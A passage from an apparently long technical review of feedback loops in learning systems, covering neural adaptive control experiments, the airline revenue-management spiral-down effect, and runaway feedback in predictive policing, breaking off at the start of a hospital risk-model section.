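| Regulator with frozen network | 0.1218 |
| Online learning, bounded | 0.0044 |
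| Online learning, too slow | 0.7096 |
| Online learning, too fast | 19.31 |
| Classical adaptive control | 0.0062 |
| Frozen network, trained to avoid identification bias | 0.2122 |

An error of 19.31 means the joint was typically about 4.4 radians from its target, and the stops are at 5 radians. That version used a learning rate of 0.5 and no clipping, so the result does not show which of the two caused the failure.

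Lippi attributes the classical controller's remaining error to its fixed formula, which cannot represent the cubic term. But the controller's result is close to the online network's, so most of the improvement seems to come from learning during operation rather than from the network's flexibility.

For the last row, Lippi restricted the network during training to models consistent with the known regulator, which removed the identification bias. Once frozen, this network did no better than the regulator alone. The result supports the claim that unbiased training does not prevent action error. However, there was little bias to remove, since the original network's output was correlated with the regulator's action only 0.041 times as strongly as with the target wave.

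In this experiment, continual learning during operation produced both the best and the worst results in the table. It can correct mistakes because a sensor compares the joint's position with a target that the network cannot alter. If the network applies the wrong force, the next sample contains an error that shows how to correct it. By contrast, when a bank charges too high an interest rate, the extra defaults this causes make the rate seem justified.

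The fix is also local, because a network that updates on one sample at a time fits the current part of the motion and loses accuracy over the rest of the range. This does no harm when the motion repeats, but Lippi suggests rehearsing stored samples for tasks that switch abruptly.

### Missing trials and larger motions

The averages cover only the 36 trials in which the frozen network did not diverge, a minority of the noise sequences. The frozen network's error of 0.1218, an apparent 40 percent improvement on the regulator, therefore applies only to those trials. The average for bounded online learning covers the same trials, so it does not show how online learning performs on the noise sequences that made the frozen network diverge.

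The figure for slow learning is also doubtful because its variance across trials was 14, which is very large for a mean of 0.71. One trial with an error of about 22.5 and 35 with errors near 0.09 would produce both numbers. If that is what happened, slow learning usually beat the frozen network but failed badly once, rather than lagging steadily behind it.

A larger doubt is what caused the 64 failures. During calibration the joint stayed near or below 0.3 radians, where the cubic term is at most about 0.004, a sixth of the noise, so the training data contained almost no trace of it. At 1 radian the term is 0.15, and at 2 radians it is 1.2. In deployment, the network began to act on the joint, and the target also moved outside the range of the training data. A model fitted to small motions can fail on large ones even if it has never influenced its own data, so part of the failure is ordinary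 extrapolation. Running the frozen network on the original small wave would have separated the effects of these two changes, but the experiment did not include that test.

The theorem about action error does not settle the question either. It assumes that the regulator keeps the loop stable for any network parameters, and that assumption did not hold in the trials that diverged.

### Controller and data as one system

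Galatolo and Lippi (2026), in *Autonomous Neural Adaptive Control as a Self-Consistent Transfer Operator*, give the loop a more general theory. Unlike the environment in the retraining theory of Perdomo and colleagues, a machine has a memory, since its next position depends on its present one. Galatolo and Lippi therefore follow two things at once, the controller's parameters θ and the distribution μ of the machine's states:

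μₙ₊₁ = P(θₙ) μₙ

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − δ·G(μₙ, θₙ)

P(θ) turns the distribution at one step into the distribution at the next, under controller θ. G is the slope of the loss averaged over the current distribution, and δ is the learning rate.

An adaptive equilibrium is a pair (μ, θ) that neither line changes. The controller keeps reproducing the same distribution of states, and the average slope on that distribution is zero, so learning stops. Like other fixed points, an adaptive equilibrium can be incorrect. In one simulation, where the learning rule included a small penalty on large parameters, the controller's cubic coefficient settled at 0.124, while the machine's was 0.15.

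To prove that an equilibrium exists, Galatolo and Lippi assume that each controller, if frozen, would lead to exactly one long-run distribution, and that this distribution changes continuously with the controller. They then only need to show that some parameters make the average slope zero on the controller's own long-run data. With one parameter, if learning pushes it up at the bottom of some range and down at the top, the push must be zero somewhere in between. For many parameters, they use the Brouwer degree, a signed count of the solutions inside a region that depends only on the push at the region's boundary. A penalty on large parameters can make that push point inward. The loss does not have to be bowl-shaped, and there may be several equilibria.

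An equilibrium is useful only if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. That requires the machine, under the equilibrium controller, to forget disturbances exponentially. It also requires every eigenvalue of the matrix

J = H + F

to have a positive real part (for the plain learning rule above). H measures how the slope changes with the parameters if the data stay as they are. F adds the effect of the new data that the new parameters produce. If both requirements hold, the controller and the distribution converge together from any nearby start, provided the learning rate is small enough. Halving an already small rate roughly doubles the time this takes.

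F can be larger than H. In one simulation, Galatolo and Lippi used a controller too simple to represent the cubic term. For its linear coefficient, H was 0.150 and F was 0.215, so the controller converged more than twice as fast as a calculation with fixed data would predict. Raising the coefficient pulls the machine towards the centre, which removes the large motions that had required a high coefficient.

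Damping matters here because β for this coefficient, in the terms of the watch-time recursion, is −F/H, or about −1.4. If an engineer completely refitted the coefficient to the long-run data from each successive controller, estimates near the equilibrium would swing more widely each time, but small learning steps on the same machine converge.

F is zero at the equilibrium if the controller can represent the cubic term exactly and the learning rule has no penalty. The controller affects which positions the machine visits, but the right correction at position x is always 0.15x³, so a controller that is right at every position stays right when the mix of positions changes. Here, the controller's influence on its own data therefore matters at the equilibrium only if the controller cannot fit every case. In the watch-time example, by contrast, the prediction changes the outcome itself.

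The simulation makes the theory look closer to practice than it is. The theory averages the slope over the whole distribution before each update, as if infinitely many copies of the machine were running side by side, whereas the online learner in the earlier experiment had one sample per step. The proofs for the oscillator also assume that only the network's final layer learns, though a small network in which all 25 parameters learned did settle in a simulation with 10,000 copies of the machine.

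### Weak excitation, a changed regulator and large steps

Galatolo and Lippi also simulated three conditions in which adaptation becomes slow or fails. The machine followed the same equation but reflected off limits at −2 and 2, and the controller had to hold it near zero.

When the target is constant, the data vary only because of noise. Lowering the noise from 0.18 to 0.10 raised the characteristic time of the slowest part of learning from about 2,300 steps to 78,000. After 40,000 steps at the lower noise level, the cubic coefficient had risen from 0 to only 0.054, while the correct value was 0.15. The controller was accurate near zero but wrong beyond about 0.5. The noise never vanishes, so the data eventually determine the coefficient. This makes the problem a milder form of the lack of persistent excitation that makes classical adaptive controllers fail.

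The simulation of deployment mismatch comes closer to isolating a cause than the 100 trials did. Galatolo and Lippi trained the controller beside a strong regulator and deployed it beside a weaker one, with more noise. The learning rule's target was always to shrink each deviation to 0.8 of its size per step. Near zero, the strong regulator alone shrank deviations to 0.25, so the controller learned to push outwards by about 0.46 of the deviation. The weak regulator alone would have met the target, but the learned push raised the factor to 1.26, and the machine's state moved away from the centre and clustered near −1.42 and 1.42.

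Changing only the regulator produced the same split, but changing only the noise did not. The controller failed because it had learned to compensate for a regulator that was no longer there, rather than because of deployment in general. When Galatolo and Lippi trained a controller beside the weak regulator from the start, no split occurred. But that controller's cubic coefficient was only 0.003, so it hardly acted on the machine, and the absence of a split is weak evidence that matched training solves the problem.

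Once online learning resumed, the split machine returned to a single cluster around zero. Much as in a burst, the wide motions during the failure provided the data needed for recovery, raising the information in the least-known direction more than a thousandfold. The machine recovered before the parameters did, and after 6,000 steps the cubic coefficient was still 0.313, about twice the correct value.

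The last simulation raised the learning rate until the equilibrium became unstable at 2.0, as the bound 2/L predicts when L, the largest curvature, is almost exactly 1. The bound is accurate here because the controller can represent the cubic term exactly, so F is zero. Between rates of 2.0 and about 2.19, the parameters flipped back and forth at every step, but the swings stopped growing and the machine stayed within about 0.08 of zero, roughly the size of its ordinary jitter. Above 2.19, the shifting parameters weakened the control so much that the deviations grew and the machine moved across its whole range. An engineer who monitored only the machine's position would have had little warning of this.

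## Airline seat controls that forecast from their own sales

An airline's booking system records only the fare each passenger paid, which depends on the fares the system had left open. The airline cannot measure what a passenger would have paid if the cheaper ticket had been unavailable, whereas the controller in the oscillator experiments had a sensor that measured how far the joint was from its target.

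Airlines sell seats in the same cabin at different fares. Holidaymakers tend to book early and want the low fare, while passengers who book late will often pay more. To avoid selling every seat before the late passengers book, an airline reserves some for high-fare buyers and stops selling the low fare when only that many remain. The number of reserved seats is called the protection level, and the airline chooses it by looking at high-fare sales on past departures of the same flight.

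### Littlewood's rule

The standard rule for two fares dates from 1972 and bears the name of its author, K. Littlewood. Selling a seat now brings in the low fare for certain. Protecting it brings in the high fare, but only if enough high-fare customers arrive. The airline should therefore protect one more seat as long as the high fare, multiplied by the chance of selling that seat at the high fare, is at least as large as the low fare. For the y-th protected seat, this means

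P(D ≥ y) ≥ f₂ / f₁

where D is the number of high-fare customers, f₁ is the high fare and f₂ is the low fare. If the low fare is 70 percent of the high one, and the forecast for D is a Poisson distribution (a standard model of random arrivals) with an average of 75, the rule protects 70 seats. The reasoning is still current. *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (2026) derives a rule of the same form for deciding how many premium seats an airline should release to economy passengers.

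Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) explain when the rule is correct in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*. Each customer must want only one kind of ticket, the low-fare customers must all arrive first, and the airline must count every high-fare customer, even those it turns away. Demand for the high fare is then a fixed quantity that the airline can estimate. Airlines try to keep the two groups apart by putting restrictions on cheap tickets. *On Policies for Single-leg Revenue Management with Limited Demand Information* (2018) gives the example of basic economy, whose drawbacks are meant to put off travellers who could pay more. But some travellers buy the cheap ticket if it is available and the expensive one if it is not, so their demand for the high fare changes with the protection level.

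### Eighty customers who would have paid 200

Suppose a plane has 100 seats, with fares of 200 and 100. Eighty customers want to fly, and all of them would pay 200, but they take the 100 fare if it is open. The airline sells the cheap seats first and protects the rest for the high fare. It protects 80 seats on the first flight, then on each later flight protects as many seats as it sold at the high fare on the flight before. Littlewood's rule gives exactly this number if the forecast is a single number equal to those sales.

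| Flight | Protected seats | Low-fare sales | High-fare sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 14,000 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 12,000 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 8,000 |

On the first flight, 20 customers buy at the low fare and the other 60 pay 200. The airline concludes that only 60 people wanted the high fare, so it protects 60 seats on the next flight, which leaves 20 more at the low fare. By the fourth flight nobody pays 200, a decline known as the spiral-down effect. Protecting every seat on every flight would have earned 16,000 per flight. Protecting every seat on only the first flight would just delay the decline by one flight, because the airline would sell 80 high-fare seats and then protect only 80 on the next flight.

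In terms of the watch-time recursion, β is 1 and the independent signal is −20, the number of customers minus the number of seats. The protection level therefore falls by 20 on every flight until it reaches zero.

The forecast is 20 too high on each of the first four flights. On the fifth, the forecast and high-fare sales are both zero, so the forecast is exactly right, but revenue is at its lowest. An analyst who judged the system by its forecast errors would think it had improved.

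This is the clearest instance of concept collapse, because the records no longer distinguish customers who would pay 200 from customers who would not. Suppose a second route has 80 customers who would never pay more than 100. Protecting no seats is the best policy there, and the booking records are the same as on the first route, with 80 low-fare sales and no high-fare sales on every flight. Although the airline has recorded every customer and turned nobody away, it no longer has any flights on which the low fare is closed to these customers, so more records of the same kind do not help, as with an adaptive controller at a constant target.

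### Which forecasts spiral

In the full paper of the same title, Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006) prove that the spiral occurs under certain conditions. The forecasting methods they study are sound in that the forecasts would converge to the pattern of sales if that pattern settled down. The fault is in the assumption that high-fare demand does not depend on the protection level. In a student thesis, *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, Eijken (2009) works through their results for several methods.

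In the simplest case, every customer would buy either ticket, the same number of customers arrive for each flight, and the airline forecasts from its whole record of past sales. If there are fewer customers than seats, the protection level falls to zero after a finite number of flights. If the numbers are equal, any starting level up to the number of seats stays unchanged. If there are more customers, the level rises until the airline protects every seat.

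A long sales record slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In Eijken's example, a plane has 60 seats and 50 such customers, the fares are 400 and 100, and the airline starts by protecting every seat for the higher fare. Revenue is 20,000 on the first flight, 17,000 on the second and 5,000 from the 257th onward. Each stage lasts about four times as long as the one before, because old, higher sales figures still count towards the forecast. On a weekly flight, the decline would take almost five years, and managers could easily mistake it for a change in the market.

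Other airlines fit a curve to past sales. For this case, Cooper and colleagues assume that high-fare sales on average equal the current protection level. Under that assumption, with a normal (bell-shaped) curve of known width, the level spirals down if the low fare is more than half the high fare, and up if it is less. If the low fare is 70 percent of the high fare, Littlewood's rule protects fewer seats than the average forecast. Sales then average that lower number, so the forecast drops and the rule protects even fewer seats. With an exponential curve, the dividing line is 1/e, or about 37 percent of the high fare. Eijken notes that low fares above half the high fare are common in practice.

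The spiral can happen even when demand exceeds capacity. Kleywegt and colleagues simulated a flight with 100 seats and about 150 customers. On average, the first 50 to arrive wanted only the low fare, the next 50 would take either and the last 50 wanted only the high fare. With the low fare at 70 percent of the high one, the best protection level was 95. The airline's model wrongly assumed two separate groups of 75, which gave a level of 70. But when the airline started at 100 and kept updating the level from its high-fare sales, the level fell to the worst possible value within about 2,000 flights in all ten simulated runs. Keeping the level at 70 did far less harm than repeatedly fitting the wrong model to new data.

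The spiral cost less, about 7 percent of revenue, in a simulation by Eijken in which half of the customers would take either ticket. Kleywegt and colleagues demonstrate the effect with mathematics and simulation rather than airline records, though they say that some practitioners know of it. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024), which reproduces a similar spiral in stock levels, calls a total collapse unrealistic because any inventory manager would correct the forecasts.

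### Repairing the demand model

One common fix is to correct for demand that sales records miss. A shop that stocks ten units and sells out records ten sales, even if fifteen people wanted one. If it then forecasts demand of ten, it will keep stocking too little. *Censored Data Forecasting* uses a Tobit model, a statistical method for data cut off at a limit. The model treats sales on a sold-out day as a minimum for demand.

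This correction works when customers leave without buying and so don't appear in the data. In the worked example, all 80 customers bought a ticket, so there was no unseen demand to add. Cooper and colleagues' result for flights with fewer customers than seats likewise assumes that the airline observes every customer.

A second repair is to model how customers choose. In 1996, Belobaba and Weatherford extended the standard airline method by adding the probability that a customer who finds the low fare closed will buy the higher one. Eijken tested this extension on the simulated flight with three forecasting methods. At a probability of 0.5, all three still spiralled down. At 0.7, one spiralled up and another stayed roughly level. The outcome therefore depends on the probability, which would be hard for an airline to determine because its definition is ambiguous. On this flight it could be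 one half or two thirds, depending on whether customers who want only the high fare count.

More general choice models estimate how likely a customer is to pick each ticket on offer, but they can also be wrong. *Network Revenue Management under a Spiked Multinomial Logit Choice Model*, by Cao, Kleywegt and Wang, reports that far more airline customers choose the cheapest available fare than the standard choice model predicts. Even a correct choice model needs data from flights on which the low fare is closed, and after the spiral the airline no longer closes it on any flight.

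Van Ryzin and McGill (2000), in *Revenue Management Without Forecasting or Optimization*, skip the forecast and adjust protection levels directly according to how often certain seats fill up. They prove that the levels converge to the optimal ones. However, their method targets optimality conditions from the same tradition as Littlewood's rule. If customers switch between fares, those conditions may describe the wrong optimum. The runs that collapsed in the simulation by Kleywegt and colleagues also used a direct adjustment method, stochastic approximation.

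### Varying prices on purpose

The airline could easily get the missing evidence by closing the low fare on one flight after the spiral. It would sell 80 tickets at 200 and earn 16,000 instead of 8,000. On the route where nobody would pay more than 100, the same test would leave the plane empty and cost the airline 8,000. Belobaba and Weatherford mention that airlines sometimes close a low fare at random to estimate how many customers will pay more.

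The test helps only if the airline also changes its model. Under the original rule, the 80 high-fare sales would set the next protection level at 80, and the spiral would start again.

Sellers with a correct model can also stop learning too early. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, study a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is true. At a price p, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under the first curve and 0.8 − 0.3p under the second. The best prices are 0.78 and 1.33 respectively. After each customer, the seller updates the probability of each curve and charges the next customer the price with the highest expected profit. At a price of 1, both curves give a purchase probability of one half, so sales at that price cannot show which curve is true.

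If the probability the seller assigns to the second curve reaches two thirds, the most profitable price is exactly 1, and learning stops. Harrison and colleagues prove that the probability can approach this point but never cross it. A seller who starts at one half therefore never identifies the second curve if it is true, and has only an even chance of identifying the first if that is true, a failure called incomplete learning. In simulations, the loss kept growing with the number of customers and reached about 27 times the ideal profit per customer after 500 customers.

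The seller can prevent this with a small change, which is to try a quite different price whenever its beliefs come close to the sticking point. The total loss then stays bounded, and with well-chosen settings it was about four customers' worth of profit after 2,000 customers. But the seller has to know where the sticking point is, which is simple only because there are just two possible curves.

A seller that knows only that demand is a straight-line function of price loses more revenue while learning. *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2014) shows that the smallest achievable loss grows with the square root of the number of periods. A hundred times as many periods means about ten times the loss, so the loss per period shrinks towards zero. Policies that vary their prices enough achieve this rate. If the seller instead always charges the best price for its current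 estimate of the line, that estimate can stay wrong. If the seller already knows the average demand at one price, perhaps because it has charged that price for years, the smallest achievable loss grows only logarithmically.

Recent work shows that incomplete learning can be the best policy for a seller that discounts future profits. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) considers a seller that updates its beliefs correctly and sets prices that respond smoothly to them. Each sale improves the estimate of the slope of demand roughly in proportion to the square of the gap between the new price and the average past price. As the seller's beliefs settle, its prices converge so quickly that the total information stays finite. The result also covers automated pricing, including by AI agents.

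Part I leaves out sellers who experiment because they value information. In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) prove that for almost every true demand line, even a seller who experiments optimally will, with probability one, end up with a wrong estimate of the slope. This is true however little the seller discounts future profits, as long as it discounts them at all. The theorem does not give the size of the error. In the paper's simulations, the true slope was −1. After 1,000 periods, the median estimate was −1.57 among sellers who started at −1.5 and −0.66 among those who started at −0.5. These sellers valued the next period's profit at 60 percent of the current one, so they were far less patient than most firms.

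The two sets of results are compatible because Keskin and Zeevi give all periods equal weight, whereas a seller that discounts the future stops experimenting when another test would cost more than the information is worth. Stopping is then reasonable even though the seller still has more to learn, unlike the airline's spiral, which halves revenue on every later flight. Kaji and colleagues also assume that all the evidence comes from the seller's own prices. Outside data or required experiments could change the result.

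Randomness can come from the learning method itself. *Learning to bid and bundle* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates an online florist that pays for search advertisements without knowing how well they work. If it bids nothing, it gets no data on paid clicks. A florist that saw only a 2 percent chance that advertisements were effective, and acted on its best estimate, never bid. It lost more than half of the achievable revenue every season. Posterior sampling avoids this trap by drawing one possible market at random, according to the current probabilities, and acting as if it were the true one. The florist first bid after an average of 50 seasons when it made one draw per season, and after about three seasons when it made a new draw in every selling period.

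In a strong market, this remedy lost slightly more money than acting on the best estimate, because the ordinary plans already produced informative data. Changing the discount also gave customers a reason to wait for a better one. The florist recorded those customers as lost sales, so it underestimated demand when many of them waited. Holding one discount for a whole season stopped the waiting, but lost 5.9 percent of the achievable revenue in a weak market and nothing in a strong one.

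## Predictive policing records that follow the patrols

Predictive policing software uses police records to forecast where crime will happen or, in other versions, who will commit it. A police department records a crime only if somebody reports it or an officer comes across it, and officers mostly come across crimes where the department has sent them. If patrols go where recorded crime is high, and add to the record there, the record may come to reflect where officers patrol more than where crime happens.

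### An urn with two colours

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this loop as a Pólya urn, a container of coloured balls in which drawing a colour can add more of it. A city has two districts, A and B, and one patrol. Each red ball stands for a recorded incident in A and each black ball for one in B. Every day has three steps:

1. The department draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back.
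2. The patrol spends the day in the district of that colour.
3. If the patrol discovers an incident, the department adds a ball of the same colour. Otherwise the urn stays as it is.

A district's chance of a patrol therefore equals its share of the recorded incidents.

Suppose the true crime rates are equal and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first discovery is equally likely in either district. If it happens in A, the urn holds two red balls and one black, so the next discovery is in A with probability 2/3. After two discoveries, the chance that A has three of the four balls is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance that B has three is also 1/3, and so is the chance of an even split. Every possible split is equally likely after any number of discoveries. In the long run A's share of the patrols converges, but the limit can be anywhere between 0 and 1. In terms of the watch-time recursion,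 β is 1 and there is no independent signal, so every share is a fixed point.

A longer starting record reduces the role of luck but preserves any old imbalance. If the urn starts with 60 red balls and 30 black because the police used to patrol A more heavily, A's final share will usually be within 0.1 of two thirds, even though the two districts have the same amount of crime.

Now let the rates differ slightly, so that a patrol discovers an incident on 11 percent of days in A and 10 percent in B. Patrols in proportion to crime would give A 52 percent of the days. But if A currently has a share p of the patrols, its share of new discoveries is

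0.11p / (0.11p + 0.10(1 − p))

which is slightly more than p unless p is 0 or 1. A's share therefore tends to rise, and in the limit A gets every patrol.

With rates this close, the records approach the limit very slowly. For them to go from even to ten to one, A's record would have to grow by a factor of about a hundred billion. Early luck matters far more in practice. If each district starts with one ball, district B, which has less crime, still has the larger record after 1,000 incidents in about a third of cases. If the rates were 20 and 10 percent, A would typically be ten to one ahead once it had about a hundred incidents.

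### Dropping records from heavily patrolled districts

The expected number of new entries from a district is its patrol probability p times its discovery rate λ, whereas the department wants to know λ alone. It can cancel p by keeping each discovered incident only with probability c/p, where c is a constant no larger than the smallest patrol probability. The expected number of entries per day is then

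p × λ × c/p = cλ

and the record grows in proportion to the true rates, wherever the patrols go. This is a relative of the Horvitz-Thompson estimator from survey sampling, which weights each observation by the inverse of its chance of selection.

Ensign and colleagues have a simple way to do this for two districts. After a discovery, the department draws a second ball and records the incident only if that ball has the other colour. Suppose district A gets 800 of 1,000 patrols and district B gets the other 200. If patrols discover incidents at rates of 11 percent in A and 10 percent in B, they find about 88 in A and 20 in B. The department keeps a fifth of the incidents from A and four fifths of those from B, which leaves 17.6 and 16 on average. Their ratio is 1.1, the same as the ratio of the two rates.

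The correction needs known patrol probabilities. A department that always patrols the top-ranked areas has only probabilities of 0 and 1, and when officers choose their own routes, the real probabilities are hard to establish. The correction also requires that every district keep getting visits. If B gets 1 percent of the patrols, 1,000 patrols discover about one incident there, and the department discards all but one of the 109 or so from A. Weighting the incidents instead of discarding them would keep the data from A, but the estimate for B would still depend on a single incident. A random holdout, in which some patrols are sent out at random, would keep the probabilities known and above zero, but it would mean spending more patrol time in quieter places.

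Even then, the correction recovers the rate at which officers discover crime, which equals the crime rate only if they search equally hard everywhere. If they stop and search people more readily in A, the corrected record still reflects that difference.

### Simulations with Oakland's drug records

Before the urn model, Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016) tested the idea on records from Oakland, California. Lum and Isaac chose drug offences because a national health survey asks people about drug use, which gave them a measure of crime that did not come from the police. They combined the survey with a synthetic population, a statistical stand-in for the city's residents, to estimate the number of drug users in each square of a grid. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city, but the police recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two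 clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as outside them.

They then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, one of the largest US vendors, for every day of 2011. PredPol adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks, in which the forecast for square n at time t is

λₙ(t) = μₙ + the sum of θω·exp(−ω(t − tᵢ)) over past crimes i in that square

Here μₙ is a baseline rate, and each recorded crime raises the forecast by θω, which then fades at rate ω. The algorithm would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across races.

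That result reflects an imbalance already in the records and involves no feedback, because the simulated patrols added nothing to the data. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac added 20 percent to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent a patrol and fed the larger numbers into later forecasts. The gap between the forecasts for targeted and other squares grew much wider than in the first run. The 20 percent was an assumption, so the simulation shows the direction of the effect but not its size in a real city.

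Ensign and colleagues used the Oakland data to test both their urn model and PredPol's algorithm. Patrols became increasingly concentrated in one area when the only input was incidents that patrols had discovered, and filtering those incidents first prevented this. The filter changes only the input, so a department could apply it to commercial software without seeing the code.

### Reports from residents

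Residents can report a crime whether or not a patrol is nearby, so their reports are at least partly an independent signal. Suppose residents of each district report 40 percent as many incidents as a daily patrol there would discover. Each district's expected entries per day are then λ(p + 0.4), with that district's own λ and p. The table gives A's long-run share of patrols in the urn model.

| Discovery rates in A and B | In proportion to crime | Discoveries only | Discoveries and reports | Reports only |
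|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 50% | anywhere from 0 to 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 11% and 10% | 52% | 100% | 55% | 52% |
| 20% and 10% | 67% | 100% | 80% | 67% |

Including crimes reported by residents stops the runaway feedback loop, but area A still gets too many patrols unless the rates are equal or the department excludes or filters the crimes that patrols discover. Ensign and colleagues reached the same general conclusion.

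Crime reporting rates vary from place to place, although the table treats them as equal. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, used a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, where 13 to 33 percent of victims went to the police, depending on the district. They generated six years of artificial crime to match the survey, trained a model like PredPol's on the reported part, and had it pick the 50 worst square kilometres each day. The model predicted 20.4 percent of the true number of hot spots in Usaquén, where 13 percent of victims reported, and 126.1 percent in Kennedy, where 28 percent did. The simulation had no patrols, so this distortion arises without feedback.

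Dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate brought the number of hot spots closer to the truth but often put them in the wrong squares, because a district-wide rate does not show which streets had the unreported crimes. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) presents an audit method that compares each area's reporting profile with those of similar areas. A mismatch may show where to investigate, but not how much crime went unreported.

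The direction of the bias is also not obvious, and reports cannot be assumed always to understate crime in black neighbourhoods. Akpinar and colleagues cite US research in which assaults with a black offender and a black victim had the highest reporting rate, 44 percent, compared with 25 to 33 percent for other combinations.

Officers can make the same mistake without software. *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 182 Colombian police captains judged which of two fictitious neighbourhoods had more crime. A neighbourhood with 120 reports and a reporting rate of 75 percent has 160 crimes, while one with 100 reports and a rate of 50 percent has 200. The captains were right 77 percent of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, but 41 percent of the time when it did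 not. An algorithm that corrected for reporting rates did not improve the captains' average accuracy, because those who ignored the rates also overrode the algorithm.

### The vendors' reply and the Los Angeles trial

In response to the Oakland study, PredPol said it did not use arrests or drug offences. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told Mic that drug crimes "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers" (*Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). The vendor of HunchLab, a rival product, also said it relied on victims' reports.

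Lum responded in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data included drug incidents without an arrest, and that any police record reflects uneven attention or uneven reporting. The first point answers the charge that the study used only arrests, but neither point shows that the loop would be as strong for burglary, which victims usually discover themselves.

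The best field evidence comes from *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), a study by researchers associated with PredPol. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three Los Angeles police divisions received a daily map with twenty boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had spare time. A random draw determined whether the algorithm or a human analyst chose the boxes, and the officers did not know which. The algorithm used reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles.

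Across whole divisions, the ethnic makeup of arrests hardly differed. In the Southwest division, for example, black people made up 66 percent of arrests on the analyst's days and 67 percent on the algorithm's. Inside the boxes, arrests were much more frequent on the algorithm's days:

| Division | Arrests, analyst's boxes | Arrests, algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, analyst | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, algorithm |
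|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests to the algorithm choosing boxes with more crime, since arrests per reported crime did not rise. That comparison depends on reported crime being the right baseline, which is part of what the critics dispute.

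The trial could have detected a large immediate change in who got arrested when an algorithm replaced an analyst, but there was no sign of one. Its estimates were less precise inside the boxes, where the patrols changed. In Southwest, the black share of arrests inside the boxes was 70 percent under the analyst and 76 percent under the algorithm, but there were so few arrests that the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the trial also could not show whether both methods were biased to the same degree.

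The experiment could not detect a feedback loop either. The method changed at random from day to day, so any distortion that built up in the division's records would have been present on the days each method was used. Arrests were not an input, so the extra arrests could not raise the next forecast, as they would have in a system trained on arrests. A proper test would assign whole areas to one method for a year or more and train each method only on the records from its own areas.

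Patrols may also prevent crime, which the urn model ignores. Akpinar and colleagues describe a trial in Pittsburgh in which about 20,000 hot-spot patrols led to only four arrests, while serious violent crime fell by 34 percent in temporary hot spots. If patrols deter more crimes than they add to the record, β is negative, as with the navigation app. A similar trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence of a reduction, so the sign of β may differ between cities and types of crime.

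### Systems and laws in 2025 and 2026

The Markup's *Crime prediction software promised to be free of biases* (2021) analysed predictions that PredPol had issued. The software was more likely to predict crime in poorer areas and in areas with fewer white residents, but The Markup could not determine whether officers had followed the predictions. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the company, by then renamed Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023.

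*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's algorithm with ordinary hot-spot maps over 300 simulated days in Baltimore. Its eight settings differed in the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents' reports counted. PredPol's algorithm detected the most crime on average in seven settings and had the smallest racial gap in police presence in five. But with PredPol's algorithm, inequality between neighbourhoods grew over time in all eight settings, compared with six for maps based on the last month and three for maps based on a longer record.

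The direction of the racial bias depended on the data. With records of aggravated assault, the algorithm shifted patrols towards black neighbourhoods, while with records of all crimes it shifted them towards white ones in most settings. The simulation assumes the city's crime records are complete and accurate and ignores deterrence, so it is better evidence about how the algorithms differ than about what would happen in Baltimore. It still weakens the case that a department can avoid the feedback loop by going back to simpler maps.

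In the United States, the R Street Institute's July 2026 review *What Works in American Policing Part 6* still describes forecasting places as promising but calls the results mixed. Forecasts about people are also in use. Techdirt's *predictive policing* page, citing 404 Media, reported in September 2026 that Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity to choose drivers for local police to stop, without suspecting the drivers of a specific crime. Retraining such a system on the results of the searches would be another case of selective recording.

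Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Forecasts about places generally fall outside that ban, but the Act separately addresses feedback loops in systems that keep learning. In the United States, police are adopting AI faster than lawmakers are regulating it, according to *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026).

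## Hospital risk models retrained after they have changed treatment

In the urn model of policing, patrols change the crime record but not the amount of crime. Hospitals, by contrast, use risk models to change the outcome. A model estimates each patient's risk of, for example, dying in intensive care, and doctors treat the patients it flags. If the treatment works, the database correctly records that patients with those symptoms survived. A model retrained on these records can make serious errors even though the records are accurate.

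### An alarm that retraining switches off

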